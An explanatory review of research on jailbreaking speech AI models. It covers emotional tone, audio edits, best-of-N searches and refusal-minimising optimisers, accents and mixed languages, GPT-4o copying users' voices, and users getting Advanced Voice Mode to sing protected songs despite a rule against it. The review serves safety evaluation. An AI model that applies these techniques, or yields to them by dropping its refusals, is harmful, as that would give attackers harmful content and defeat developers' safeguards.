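An emotional voice goes with a weaker internal refusal signal, but this does little to explain why the model answers. A model that is about to answer a request would probably have a weaker refusal signal whatever the cause. Unusual audio, deference to urgency or a misheard word could each produce the same drop.

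They also intervened. A layer contains many attention heads, small components that pass information from one part of the input to another. Qian and Li gave each of 784 heads a score:

$$I = \text{AUC} \times |\Delta\text{Ref}|$$

AUC measures how well the head's activity distinguishes harmful answers from refusals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. $\Delta\text{Ref}$ is the change in similarity to the average refusal when the voice goes from neutral to panicked. A head scores highly only if it is related to refusing and responds to tone. The highest-scoring head, head 11 in layer 14, had an AUC of 0.81 and a change of 0.27, which gives a score of about 0.22.

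The researchers replaced the head's activity with activity from a harmless state, on examples that they had not used to choose the head. This made harmful answers less frequent. Replacing half of the activity had an intermediate effect, and inserting random activity changed little. These results are better evidence than the similarity scores because they suggest that the head contributes to the behaviour rather than just changing along with it.

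The analysis doesn't show that the head is the only or even the main place where tone affects refusals. Other heads might produce the same result, and Qian and Li give the direction of the change but not its size. They call the analysis exploratory and don't assume that GPT-4o works the same way. To find out why tone matters, researchers would need to compare an urgent voice with an equally unusual relaxed one, and check separately that the model understood every word of both.

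## Do background noise and altered audio weaken refusals?

Background noise and edited audio rarely have much effect on a model that refuses well if the attacker gets only one try. Most single edits change the attack success rate by a few percentage points, and many lower it. An attacker who can send dozens or thousands of altered copies of a request succeeds much more often, because only one has to work.

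### What each edit does to a recording

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Making the recording louder multiplies all the numbers by the same amount. Adding traffic or music adds in the numbers from a second recording. Engineers describe the balance between the two with the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB):

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

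Here $P$ is the average power of each sound. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power, and at 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise.

An echo adds delayed, quieter copies of the voice, so the end of one syllable overlaps the start of the next. Speed-changing software lengthens or shortens the recording, usually without altering the pitch. Raising the pitch by $s$ semitones multiplies every frequency by $2^{s/12}$, so eight semitones would take a man's voice from 120 to about 190 vibrations per second. Compression, as in an MP3 file, discards detail that listeners hardly miss. Added silence changes only the timing of the words.

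Mild versions of these edits leave speech easy to follow. For their 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues checked 160 edited recordings and found that transcription software had an average word error rate of 1.9%. Mild edits could still weaken refusals, as an unusual tone might, if the model learned to refuse mostly from examples of clean, calm speech. Heavier edits could garble the request and make a harmful answer less likely.

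### One edit at a time

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, tested 20 separate audio edits on nine models. They turned 4,700 harmful questions into synthetic speech, 2,497 with openly harmful wording and 2,203 with subtler wording. They tried each version once and counted an answer as a success if the classifier Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful and it was more than 50 words long. To save money, they tested GPT-4o-Audio on about a tenth of the questions.

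The table covers the openly harmful questions. The top row gives the attack success rate for unedited speech, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Edit | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-13B | VITA-1.5 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (attack success, %) | 16.8 | 31.3 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 0.7 |
| Crowd noise | −7.7 | +27.6 | +4.4 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Machine noise | −6.1 | +28.6 | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
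| White noise | −4.6 | +22.3 | +0.4 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Half speed | −4.4 | +16.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 1.5 times speed | +1.1 | −22.9 | −0.5 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Pitch down 8 semitones | −5.1 | +11.5 | +3.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Pitch up 8 semitones | −3.2 | +24.1 | +4.4 | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| First second 5 times louder | −4.3 | +20.5 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

On Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the attack success rate. Cheng and colleagues call this robustness, but the model may sometimes have misunderstood the question instead of refusing it. SpeechGPT's rate fell from 14.1% to 0.5% when the pitch rose by eight semitones, very likely because it misunderstood the questions. It was already bad at understanding ordinary speech.

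Editing the audio barely changed how often GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 counted two harmful answers to the 262 unedited questions, and the most effective edits added four more. Three volunteers who marked the answers to the unedited questions counted three, five and six, so the increase is within the range of disagreement between judges.

The two SALMONN models were the exception, with large changes in both directions. They had learned few refusals, so the edits may have affected how often they gave a long, relevant answer rather than how often they refused. On the subtly worded questions, none of the 20 edits raised any other model's rate by more than 2.7 points.

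The noise results are weak evidence about loud places such as bars, though, because the noise was probably faint. Cheng and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio as −30 dB, which would drown out the speech, but they presumably mean that the noise was 30 dB quieter than the voice.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested a much wider range of noise levels, from almost drowning out the request to barely audible. They also varied speed, pitch, volume, echo and music. No single edit raised the attack success rate on direct requests by more than about five percentage points on any model they tested. Noise seemed to work best when it was quieter than the speech, and background voices rarely helped. The success rate dropped close to zero above three times normal speed, probably because the models could no longer make out the request.

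### Why some models are more easily disturbed

Cheng and colleagues plotted the internal states of three models as they processed edited recordings. In all three, the encoder's output grouped recordings by type of edit, so noisy questions sat together regardless of topic. By the eighth layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, recordings had begun to group by meaning instead, and by the last layer the edited versions had mostly merged with the originals. In SALMONN-7B, the edited versions stayed separate from the originals through the last layer, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 fell between the other two models.

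This fits the idea that edits disturb a model when it doesn't filter them out. But the three models compared also differ in how much safety training they had, so the comparison can't show that poor filtering caused the harmful answers.

An experiment with typed questions, which a model can't mishear, gives better evidence that sound alone can disturb a refusal. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang and colleagues typed their harmful questions into the same four open models and attached a clip of silence or random noise, lasting 2 to 14 seconds, to each question.

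Qwen-Audio gave at least one harmful answer in five tries to 19.7% of the questions when no clip was attached. Adding a clip changed that figure by as much as 32.6 percentage points, depending on the clip's type and length. Random noise affected all four models. Silence affected both Qwen models but affected the SALMONN models only slightly. The researchers found that a clip shifted the model's internal representation of the question to a different region, where its refusals were hard to predict.

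These are older models, and the attack needs a text box as well as a microphone, so it wouldn't work over a phone line. But it does suggest that refusals in some models depend on features of the input unrelated to the request.

### Searching for a version that works

Attackers who can send many recordings don't need to know which edit works. Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking on this principle. They recorded 159 harmful requests in human voices and made up to 7,200 versions of each, with random combinations of speed, pitch, volume, noise, music and background speech. At least one version worked for 59% of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% on GPT-4o's Realtime service and 87% on the open model DiVA. (They turned off Google's optional safety filter.)

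The study also measured how often unedited recordings succeeded when repeated, a control that most best-of-N studies lack. With 500 tries, edited recordings succeeded on three times as many requests as unedited ones on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So the edits increased success beyond what repetition alone achieved.

What they add seems to be variety, rather than a reliable way past the refusal. When the researchers replayed recordings that had worked, they worked again only about 15% of the time. They found no clear link between the subject of a request and the edits that succeeded on it. Success did grow predictably with the number of versions, roughly following

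$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each model. As $N$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. For audio, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 versions predicted the rate at 7,200 to within 2.5 percentage points on average. Whether the trend continues until every request succeeds is unknown.

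Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller search, testing 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 questions. The share of questions with at least one success rose from 13.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2-Audio, from 3.4% to 47.7% on VITA-1.5 and from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o-Audio. They did not repeat the unedited audio 32 times for comparison. For GPT-4o-Audio, 32 independent attempts at the original success rate could succeed on up to $1-0.993^{32}$, or about 20%, of the questions, so repetition alone could explain the rise to 8.4%.

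*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an optimiser instead of random sampling. Its benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud by synthetic voices. For each recording, the optimiser looked for the mixture of seven edits that made the model's reply least like a refusal. The edits were changes to volume, speed and pitch, tiny cuts, fades, added natural sounds, and tones too low or high for people to hear. These edits are mostly familiar, but tuning the mixture against a particular model goes beyond an ordinary spoken jailbreak.

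Song and colleagues report that edited recordings made models significantly less safe, but their measures gave conflicting results. One counted replies without a stock refusal phrase, and another used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply broke a safety policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase, unedited → edited (%) | Policy violation, unedited → edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 → 43.3 | 57.7 → 47.1 |
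| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 → 52.6 | 66.4 → 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 → 67.4 | 58.0 → 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 → 73.7 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 23.5 → 31.4 | 35.0 → 24.9 |

Refusal phrases became rarer on all five models, but so did policy violations. The replies also became less relevant to the request. The optimiser was rewarded for avoiding refusals, not for getting useful answers, and it seems to have found recordings that confused the models. (The drop in violations is itself uncertain. The unedited violation rates match the paper's main results exactly while the other unedited scores don't, so the two sides of that comparison may cover different sets of requests.)

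The optimiser chose speed changes and fades most often, from which Song and colleagues infer that these edits have the strongest effect. This is hard to confirm because they give no success rates for single edits. They found that transcripts drifted sharply from the original meaning below 0.6 times or above 1.2 times normal speed. Both speeds used in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* fall outside that range, which might explain some of its odd results.

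### All the attacks in one test

These studies used different requests, models and judges, so their figures can't be ranked against one another. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University ran the main types of attack through the same test, using the 100 harmful requests and ten open models described earlier. The table shows the averages with no added defence. The times are computing time per request and exclude the time needed to play a recording aloud.

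| Attack | Versions tried | Attack success (%) | Preparation (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 1 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Known type of text jailbreak, read aloud | 1 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 1 | 16.5 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| Story or role-play | 1 | 37.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| Edited audio | 20 | 22.3 | 33.5 | 58.5 |
| Different speaking styles and languages | 20 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 74.8 |

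The edits were random combinations of changes to speed, pitch, volume, filtering, noise, echo, compression and silence. One of the 20 versions was always the unedited recording, so this attack could hardly score below plain speech. The same was true of the search over speaking styles.

The table doesn't show that speaking styles beat stories, because the story got one try and the styles got 20. Twenty different stories would probably have succeeded on more than 37.6% of the requests, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that. Comparing best-of-N results across studies is also unreliable, because N varies so much. In *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues made 18 versions of each request for one attack and 600 for another.

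The models in the Taiwan test always chose their most likely next word, so playing the same recording 20 times should have produced nearly the same answer each time. The extra successes must therefore come from the changes in the audio. But this doesn't mean that edits usually weaken refusals. With a borderline request, a small edit could make the model answer or make it refuse, and a best-of-20 count only captures the changes towards answering.

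Most requests weren't close to the boundary between a refusal and an answer. If each version had an independent 7.1% chance of success, 20 versions would succeed on about 77% of requests ($1-0.929^{20}$), but edited audio succeeded on only 22.3%. The models also differed widely. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22% of requests in plain speech and 62% with edits. Four models that had answered at most 1% of the plain requests answered at most 6% with edits. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, went from 0% to only 1% with edited audio, but a single story worked on it 45% of the time.

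### Which attacks suit a live conversation?

A story suits a live conversation best because software can prepare one in about five seconds, a person can write one before calling, and it needs only one try. The recorded stories averaged 25 seconds, compared with six for a plain request, but were still short enough to say in one turn.

Editing a single recording is even quicker, at under two seconds, but the attacker has to try 20 edited recordings. Playing them all aloud would take about two and a quarter minutes, not counting the assistant's replies. Playing the 7,200 versions that Hughes and colleagues used would take 12 hours at six seconds each. A live assistant may also remember the requests it has just refused, so the attacker might have to keep hanging up and starting again.

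These searches are more practical for someone with developer access, who can send audio files automatically without playing them aloud. The single-edit results better reflect the conditions of an ordinary caller in a noisy room or on a bad line, and those effects are small on models that refuse well.

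## Are accents and less-supported languages a way round refusals?

On most models tested, requests in other languages get past refusals more often than requests in English, usually by a few percentage points. A regional accent has almost no effect by itself. The high figures for accents come from recordings with heavy reverberation added, or from synthetic voices reading a language they weren't built for. Most spoken tests use major European languages. For languages with much less training data, the evidence comes mainly from typed requests.

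### Accent, dialect and language

An accent changes only how words sound. If a Glaswegian and a Texan both ask "Can I take two of these tablets at once?", a good transcriber writes the same sentence for both. A dialect also changes vocabulary and grammar, so some of the difference survives in a transcript, and a different language replaces nearly all the words. In a cascaded pipeline, a dialect or another language therefore reaches the text model, while an accent usually doesn't.

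Dialects and less common languages could weaken refusals because developers write most of their safety training data in English. A model can learn to understand Yoruba from ordinary text without training on many refusals in it. Speech recognition errors could also help an attacker, as they might with an unusual tone of voice.

Let $u$ be the chance that a model understands a request, and $r$ the chance that it refuses a harmful request it has understood. Ignoring lucky guesses,

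$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = u\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a model understands 95% of English requests and refuses 95% of the harmful ones it understands. It then gives harmful answers to about 5% of all harmful requests. In another language, it understands only 40% of requests and refuses 80% of the harmful ones it understands, so the rate is 8%. If the next version understands 90% of requests in that language but gets no new safety training and still refuses 80%, the rate rises to 18%.

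### Six languages, typed and spoken

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested harmful requests in different languages and accents on five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. They picked models that had done well at refusing harmful requests in an earlier test. They machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into five languages, had synthetic voices read them, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table shows the average attack success rate.

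| Language | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| French | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Portuguese | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Italian | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| German | 3.9 | 12.3 |

The paper's abstract puts the success rate of multilingual audio at 3.1 times that of text, but that ratio holds only for German. Across all six languages, the rates are 6.2% for speech and 3.9% for text, a ratio of 1.6. Without German, they are 5.0% and 3.9%. German's high rate is odd because it is not a less-supported language. Roh and colleagues suggest that the sounds of particular languages may matter, but they didn't test this.

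The models understood the other five languages less well than English, answering 58% to 66% of simple spoken questions correctly, compared with 90% in English. Poorer understanding should have reduced the number of harmful answers, but the number rose. This suggests that the models refused less reliably in those languages, even when they understood the request.

### Regional accents and borrowed voices

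To test accents, Roh and colleagues used 400 of the requests in English. Six of the synthetic voices came from software trained on the English spoken in Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. The average attack success rate for these voices ranged from 2.1% for the Nigerian to about 3% for the Singaporean, compared with 2.0% for the American voice.

They also had voices built for other languages read English text, and called the results synthetic accents. The rate varied from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese one. The seven voices average 12.8%. (The paper gives 11.4%, probably because it includes an eighth voice that it doesn't list.)

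These results are weak evidence about people who speak English as a second language. A Japanese person who speaks English has learned roughly how to pronounce English words, whereas software built for Japanese may apply Japanese pronunciation to English spelling. The paper gives no word error rates for these voices, so it's unclear how much of the speech was intelligible.

According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found the SALMONN models much less robust with certain accents. But those models rarely refused even without the accents, so the result is weak evidence of how an accent affects a model that usually refuses.

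### How much came from reverberation

In Roh and colleagues' paper, a Kenyan-accented voice succeeded 61% of the time on MERaLiON, but only after the researchers added reverberation, the blur of reflections that a room adds to speech. The same reverberation raised the American voice's rate to 44%. The accent alone didn't cause the increase, since without editing the Kenyan voice succeeded 4.0% of the time, slightly less than the American voice (4.9%).

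The table averages the published rates over all five models.

| Speech | Unedited (%) | Single echo (%) | Room reverberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 2.0 | 2.5 | 27.7 |
| English in six regional accents | 2.5 | 10.1 | 32.2 |
| English read by seven foreign-language voices | 12.8 | 20.9 | 26.7 |
| Five other languages | 7.1 | 21.1 | 29.9 |

Reverberation had a large effect on every group and left only small differences between them. A single echo barely affected the American voice but raised the rate by about eight points for regional accents and by 14 for other languages. An accent that makes no difference on a clear line might therefore matter when the sound is poor.

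The reverberation figures are open to doubt, though. The researchers describe the effect as that of an ordinary room, but a good transcriber had a word error rate of 38% on the American voice and 101% on the Kenyan one. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words.) A model seems unlikely to have usefully answered so many requests that a transcriber couldn't make out. Some of the answers may have contained harmful material without being much use to the attacker. Single edits also had much smaller effects in tests by Hughes and colleagues.

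Roh and colleagues note that edits which cause more transcription errors also tend to make jailbreaks more successful. An exception in their data is the simulated whisper applied to the Kenyan voice. It gave that voice its worst transcripts, with more than three errors for every word spoken, but the attack success rate rose only from about 2% to 3%.

### Real voices in five languages

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people. Fifty-two researchers prepared requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the main results come from the 26 who agreed to release their data. In the spoken tests, participants read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question. GPT-5.5 judged the answers from eight models.

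Models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of the requests in other languages. Three quarters of the test paired a written request with a recording of silence or noise. But a statistical analysis found that the gap between English and German, Italian or Spanish was wider when people spoke the harmful part than when the whole request was text. For French, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

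The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Switching from English to Spanish roughly doubled the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer, while switching from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 to the open model Voxtral multiplied them by 30. Voxtral gave unsafe answers to about 14% of requests in English and 28% in Spanish and French. GPT-realtime-2 stayed below 3% in every language.

Nearly a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, such as whether women are less logical than men, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from tests about weapons or fraud.

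### Switching languages mid-sentence

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) imitated this by replacing about half the words in 100 harmful requests with words from a second language. They used the same five languages as *RedVox*, and native speakers checked the text and the synthetic audio. GPT-4.1 sorted nine models' answers into refusals, harmful answers and off-target replies, which neither refused nor addressed the request.

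| Spoken request | Refused (%) | Off-target (%) | Harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language throughout | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two languages, neither of them English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference on average. Mixing two other languages reduced refusals by 12 percentage points, but off-target replies accounted for most of that drop. Some models that usually refuse were affected more than average. GPT-4o's harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 16.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 2.7% to 7.9%.

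The models also understood mixed speech less well. They helped with 70.9% of harmless requests in one language but only 55.7% when the request mixed two languages other than English. If only their understanding had changed, harmful answers should have become rarer too. But the share of harmful answers, excluding off-target replies, rose from about 17% to 23%, so refusals probably weakened.

In another test, the researchers added nonsense words around the dangerous terms. With the most nonsense words added, the average rate of harmful answers across all the language settings rose from 18.4% to 24.6%. This fits the idea that a model may fail to refuse if it doesn't recognise the key words, even when it follows the rest of the request.

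### Languages and dialects tested in writing

Most, and perhaps all, published safety tests in African and South Asian languages, and in Arabic and Chinese dialects, use typed requests, so they can't be used to tell what happens when a model also has to recognise the speech.

The most detailed of these tests is *TukaBench*, by Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026). Native speakers translated or adapted harmful requests for seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Across 16 models, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six of those languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Results varied widely by model, with harmful answers rising from 13.9% to 32.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but falling from 23.1% to 9.0% for Grok 4.

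A model can get better at understanding a language without getting better at refusing harmful requests in it. For example, on a set of Amharic requests, Grok 4.3 gave fewer off-target answers than the older Grok 3 (27.4% against 50.2%) but more harmful ones (18.4% against 13.1%). In most of the other languages, the newer model gave fewer harmful answers, so better understanding doesn't have to make a model less safe.

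Poor translation can also make a language look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested conversations translated into four African languages with Google Translate. When people translated them instead, the jailbreak success rate rose by 12% in isiXhosa and more than quadrupled in isiZulu.

For South Asia, *IndicJR* (2026) has about 45,000 typed prompts in 12 languages. Part of it tests whether using native or Roman script affects refusals, a choice that has no equivalent in speech. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) covers Singlish, Malay, Tamil and Chinese as people write them in Singapore.

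Written prompts in Arabic dialects don't seem to be an easy way round refusals. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), seven models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of 500 harmful prompts. The exact rates are uncertain because a human disagreed with the automatic judge on 22% of a sample of answers.

*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner with prompts in Shanghainese and Cantonese. The attack was automated, with one model writing prompts and another scoring the replies until a reply scored high enough. Someone who simply asked a harmful question in Cantonese would probably succeed much less often.

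### How garbled answers distort the count

Poor understanding can make a model look safe, as it probably did for SpeechGPT. In *SpeechJBB*, SALMONN's share of harmful answers fell from 24.8% when the request was in one language to 10.7% when it mixed two languages other than English. Most of its other answers counted as refusals, but SALMONN probably hadn't become better at recognising harm. It also refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language and could barely transcribe speech, and Ceccatelli and colleagues counted empty replies as refusals.

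GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in *RedVox*, at 1.1%. But Savoldi and colleagues classed another 9.9% of its answers as "safe by accident", meaning that the model misunderstood the request and its answer was harmless.

Garbled or unhelpful answers can also count as unsafe. A judge may react to dangerous words in a reply that only repeats the request, and some scoring rules treat any failure to refuse as a violation. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, reports this problem in an earlier benchmark that had found models much less safe in Arabic than in English. The model's developers checked a sample of answers by hand and found that many the benchmark had marked unsafe were harmless. They changed one of the benchmark's rules so that either a refusal or a balanced answer to a sensitive regional question would pass.

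Automatic judges are least reliable for some of the languages where researchers most need them. In *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. In *SpeechJBB*, its agreement with people was lowest for mixtures of two languages other than English. Most disagreements among *SpeechJBB*'s human annotators were about whether a reply was harmful or just off-target. The drop in refusals is therefore more certain than the rise in harmful answers.

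### When the assistant misunderstands the speaker

For most people, the bigger risk is that an assistant misunderstands or wrongly refuses an innocent request. Results for the harmless requests in *SpeechJBB* suggest that mixing languages increases misunderstandings more than wrongful refusals. Off-target replies rose from 4.6% for requests in one language to 16.7% for mixtures without English, while wrongful refusals rose from about 25% to 28%.

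Savoldi and colleagues compared five native English speakers with 13 non-native speakers. Non-native speakers got slightly worse results on most models, but the difference was negligible or not statistically significant on five of the eight. The largest difference was on GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native speakers a harmless answer to something they hadn't asked. The groups were small, and each participant recorded a different set of requests, so the requests may account for some of the difference. All the requests were harmful or stereotyped, so the test couldn't measure wrongful refusals.

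Dialect can affect refusals in the other direction. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused typed prompts less often when users wrote in a dialect than when they stated their identity. For political prompts, the refusal rate was 8.2% with a stated identity and almost zero with dialect. If those prompts were harmless, the lower rate reflects better service for dialect users rather than weaker protection.

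An accent may also change an answer without causing a refusal. *VIBE* (2026) played real accented speech to audio models and found that the speaker's accent affected the models' answers, especially when they were asked for advice. The same pattern appeared in a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers.

### What developers publish

Few developers report how safe their speech models are in languages other than English. Savoldi and colleagues checked the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety results for 11. Only three of those had results for any language besides English. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had the widest coverage, with spoken tests in eight languages, but Microsoft didn't release the data. The model still gave unsafe answers to 16.1% of the requests in *RedVox*.

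According to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI tested accents by using its text-to-speech software to produce English requests in 27 voices, based on speakers from a wide range of countries. It found no difference in refusals between voices, and only a slight, statistically insignificant drop in accuracy on general tasks compared with its standard voices. It didn't publish refusal rates for individual voices, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the test could have detected.

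## Can a speech model be made to imitate a person or sing a protected song?

A speech-native model can imitate other people's voices, and in testing GPT-4o occasionally copied its user's voice without being asked. OpenAI uses training and an automatic check to keep ChatGPT to a fixed list of voices, and the best-known recordings from 2024 don't clearly show anyone getting it to use a voice outside that list. Getting it to sing was easier, and within about a week of Advanced Voice Mode's wide release, users had it singing the Beatles and rapping Cardi B.

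### Why one model can have many voices

Unlike a cascaded pipeline, a speech-native model produces its voice with the user's recording as part of its input. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, which means that it generates its output in small pieces and bases each one on everything that came before. If $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ are the pieces of sound so far, the model estimates

$$p(a_t \mid a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

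for each possible next piece $a_t$, and picks a likely one. (This is simplified, since the conversation also contains text.) The earlier pieces include the user's speech as well as the model's own. A model that has trained on recordings of many people has learned how many kinds of voice continue, and nothing in the formula restricts it to one of them.

ChatGPT's normal voice depends on the same ability. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to reply in the voice of a sample in the system message, which also holds the developer's instructions for the conversation. The user's speech is another voice sample, so the model could also reply in the user's voice.

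Full-duplex models also retain a lot of information about the user's voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether the internal states of two such models reveal who is speaking. It used the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. The rate was 28.5% for SALM-Duplex and 6.4% for Moshi, compared with 50% for guessing, so Moshi's states identified speakers well. A model needs this information to copy a voice, though storing it doesn't mean the model can do so.

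### The "No!" recording

With the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI published a recording in which the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer it was talking to. OpenAI says the copying was unintentional and that such cases are rare, but gives no rate.

It linked some of the cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user, which can happen when someone is using the phone hands-free while driving or coughs. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut short or malformed.

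This suggests that when a turn contains only a cough, the most likely continuation of the recording may be the user finishing their sentence. The model then generates the user's side of the conversation in the user's voice. Text models can make a similar mistake and write the user's next message. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits the cases the company describes.

Tangermann's *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission* misleadingly compares the behaviour to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a model's input. Nobody planted anything in this case. But if a cough can set off the behaviour by accident, an attacker might be able to set it off on purpose, so OpenAI needed a safeguard that worked regardless of the cause.

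### How OpenAI keeps the model to its own voices

OpenAI first limited ChatGPT to preset voices made with voice actors, then trained GPT-4o to use only those voices. In all the audio examples from the later stage of training, the ideal reply used the voice in the system message, whatever the user sounded like. This training makes a wrong voice less likely but can't rule one out, because the model can still produce other voices.

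The last safeguard is a separate classifier that checks the model's speech while the model generates it. The system blocks the output and ends the conversation if the speaker doesn't match the preset voice the user chose, even if it matches another of OpenAI's voices.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the classifier works. Speaker-matching software usually converts a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that depends mainly on who is talking, then measures how close two lists are. The software needs some speech to compare, so a user might hear a moment of the wrong voice before the system blocks it.

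OpenAI reports two scores for the classifier. If $C$ is the number of wrong voices it caught, $M$ the number it missed and $F$ the number of false alarms, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+M} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+F}$$

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The second row comes from a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, so a bad result for one of them might not show. OpenAI acknowledges that it disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary, but this is barely visible in the table. If both tests had the same mix of right and wrong voices, a precision of 0.95 would mean about a quarter more false alarms than 0.96, but because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 60%.

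Precision also depends on how common wrong voices were in the test. If half the test conversations contained one and the classifier caught every one, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4.2% of the normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a wrong voice, the classifier would wrongly cut off about 417 people for each real case. These proportions are invented, and the true false-alarm rate is probably much lower, since users would hardly put up with that. But OpenAI hasn't published the proportion of wrong voices in its test, so readers can't tell from the precision score how often the check interrupts a normal conversation.

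### What "100% of meaningful deviations" covers

OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk is minimal because its system "currently catches 100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice". The tests included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human voices.

The claim is about detecting wrong voices. The model may still produce them, and OpenAI still lists unintentional voice generation as a weakness. The result comes from OpenAI's own tests in August 2024, and the company didn't publish the number of clips. That number matters because a classifier that catches all $n$ wrong voices in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). For 300 clips that is 1%, and for 30 it is about 10%.

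OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful", which makes it the hardest word to interpret. A preset voice can put on a Scottish accent or copy a politician's pauses and catchphrases while still sounding like the same voice. A classifier that matches speakers should let a harmless accent through, but it may then let through an impression too. OpenAI also doesn't report how many test clips came from people deliberately trying to get past the check.

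### The rules on singing

With a song, the model could break the rules without changing its voice. It might repeat protected lyrics, sing a protected tune or reproduce part of a recording from its training data.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio. It adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations, which should help catch lyrics, and built new filters to detect and block music in the output. For the small early trial of Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing.

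OpenAI published no success rates for any of these measures. It listed copyrighted content among the risks for which its safeguards were new or still in development, and said it would track how well they worked. The instruction not to sing is probably the weakest measure, because it is just more text for the model to take into account, and a user can try to persuade the model to ignore it, as with any other rule.

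Lyric filters in music generators can also miss whole languages. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) tested whether song generators would recreate songs from their training data when given the exact lyrics. It found that commercial generators filtered copyrighted English lyrics, but one of them, Suno, had no such filter for Chinese songs and recreated copyrighted ones. Voice assistants are a different kind of system and may not have this gap, but the result is a reason to test their filters in several languages.

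### What users got Advanced Voice Mode to do

In the clearest public case of singing, AJ Smith, an AI architect at S&P Global, posted a video of himself and ChatGPT singing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" together. According to Futurism, a leaked version of ChatGPT's instructions included a rule against singing or humming, so OpenAI had apparently kept that rule after the early trial.

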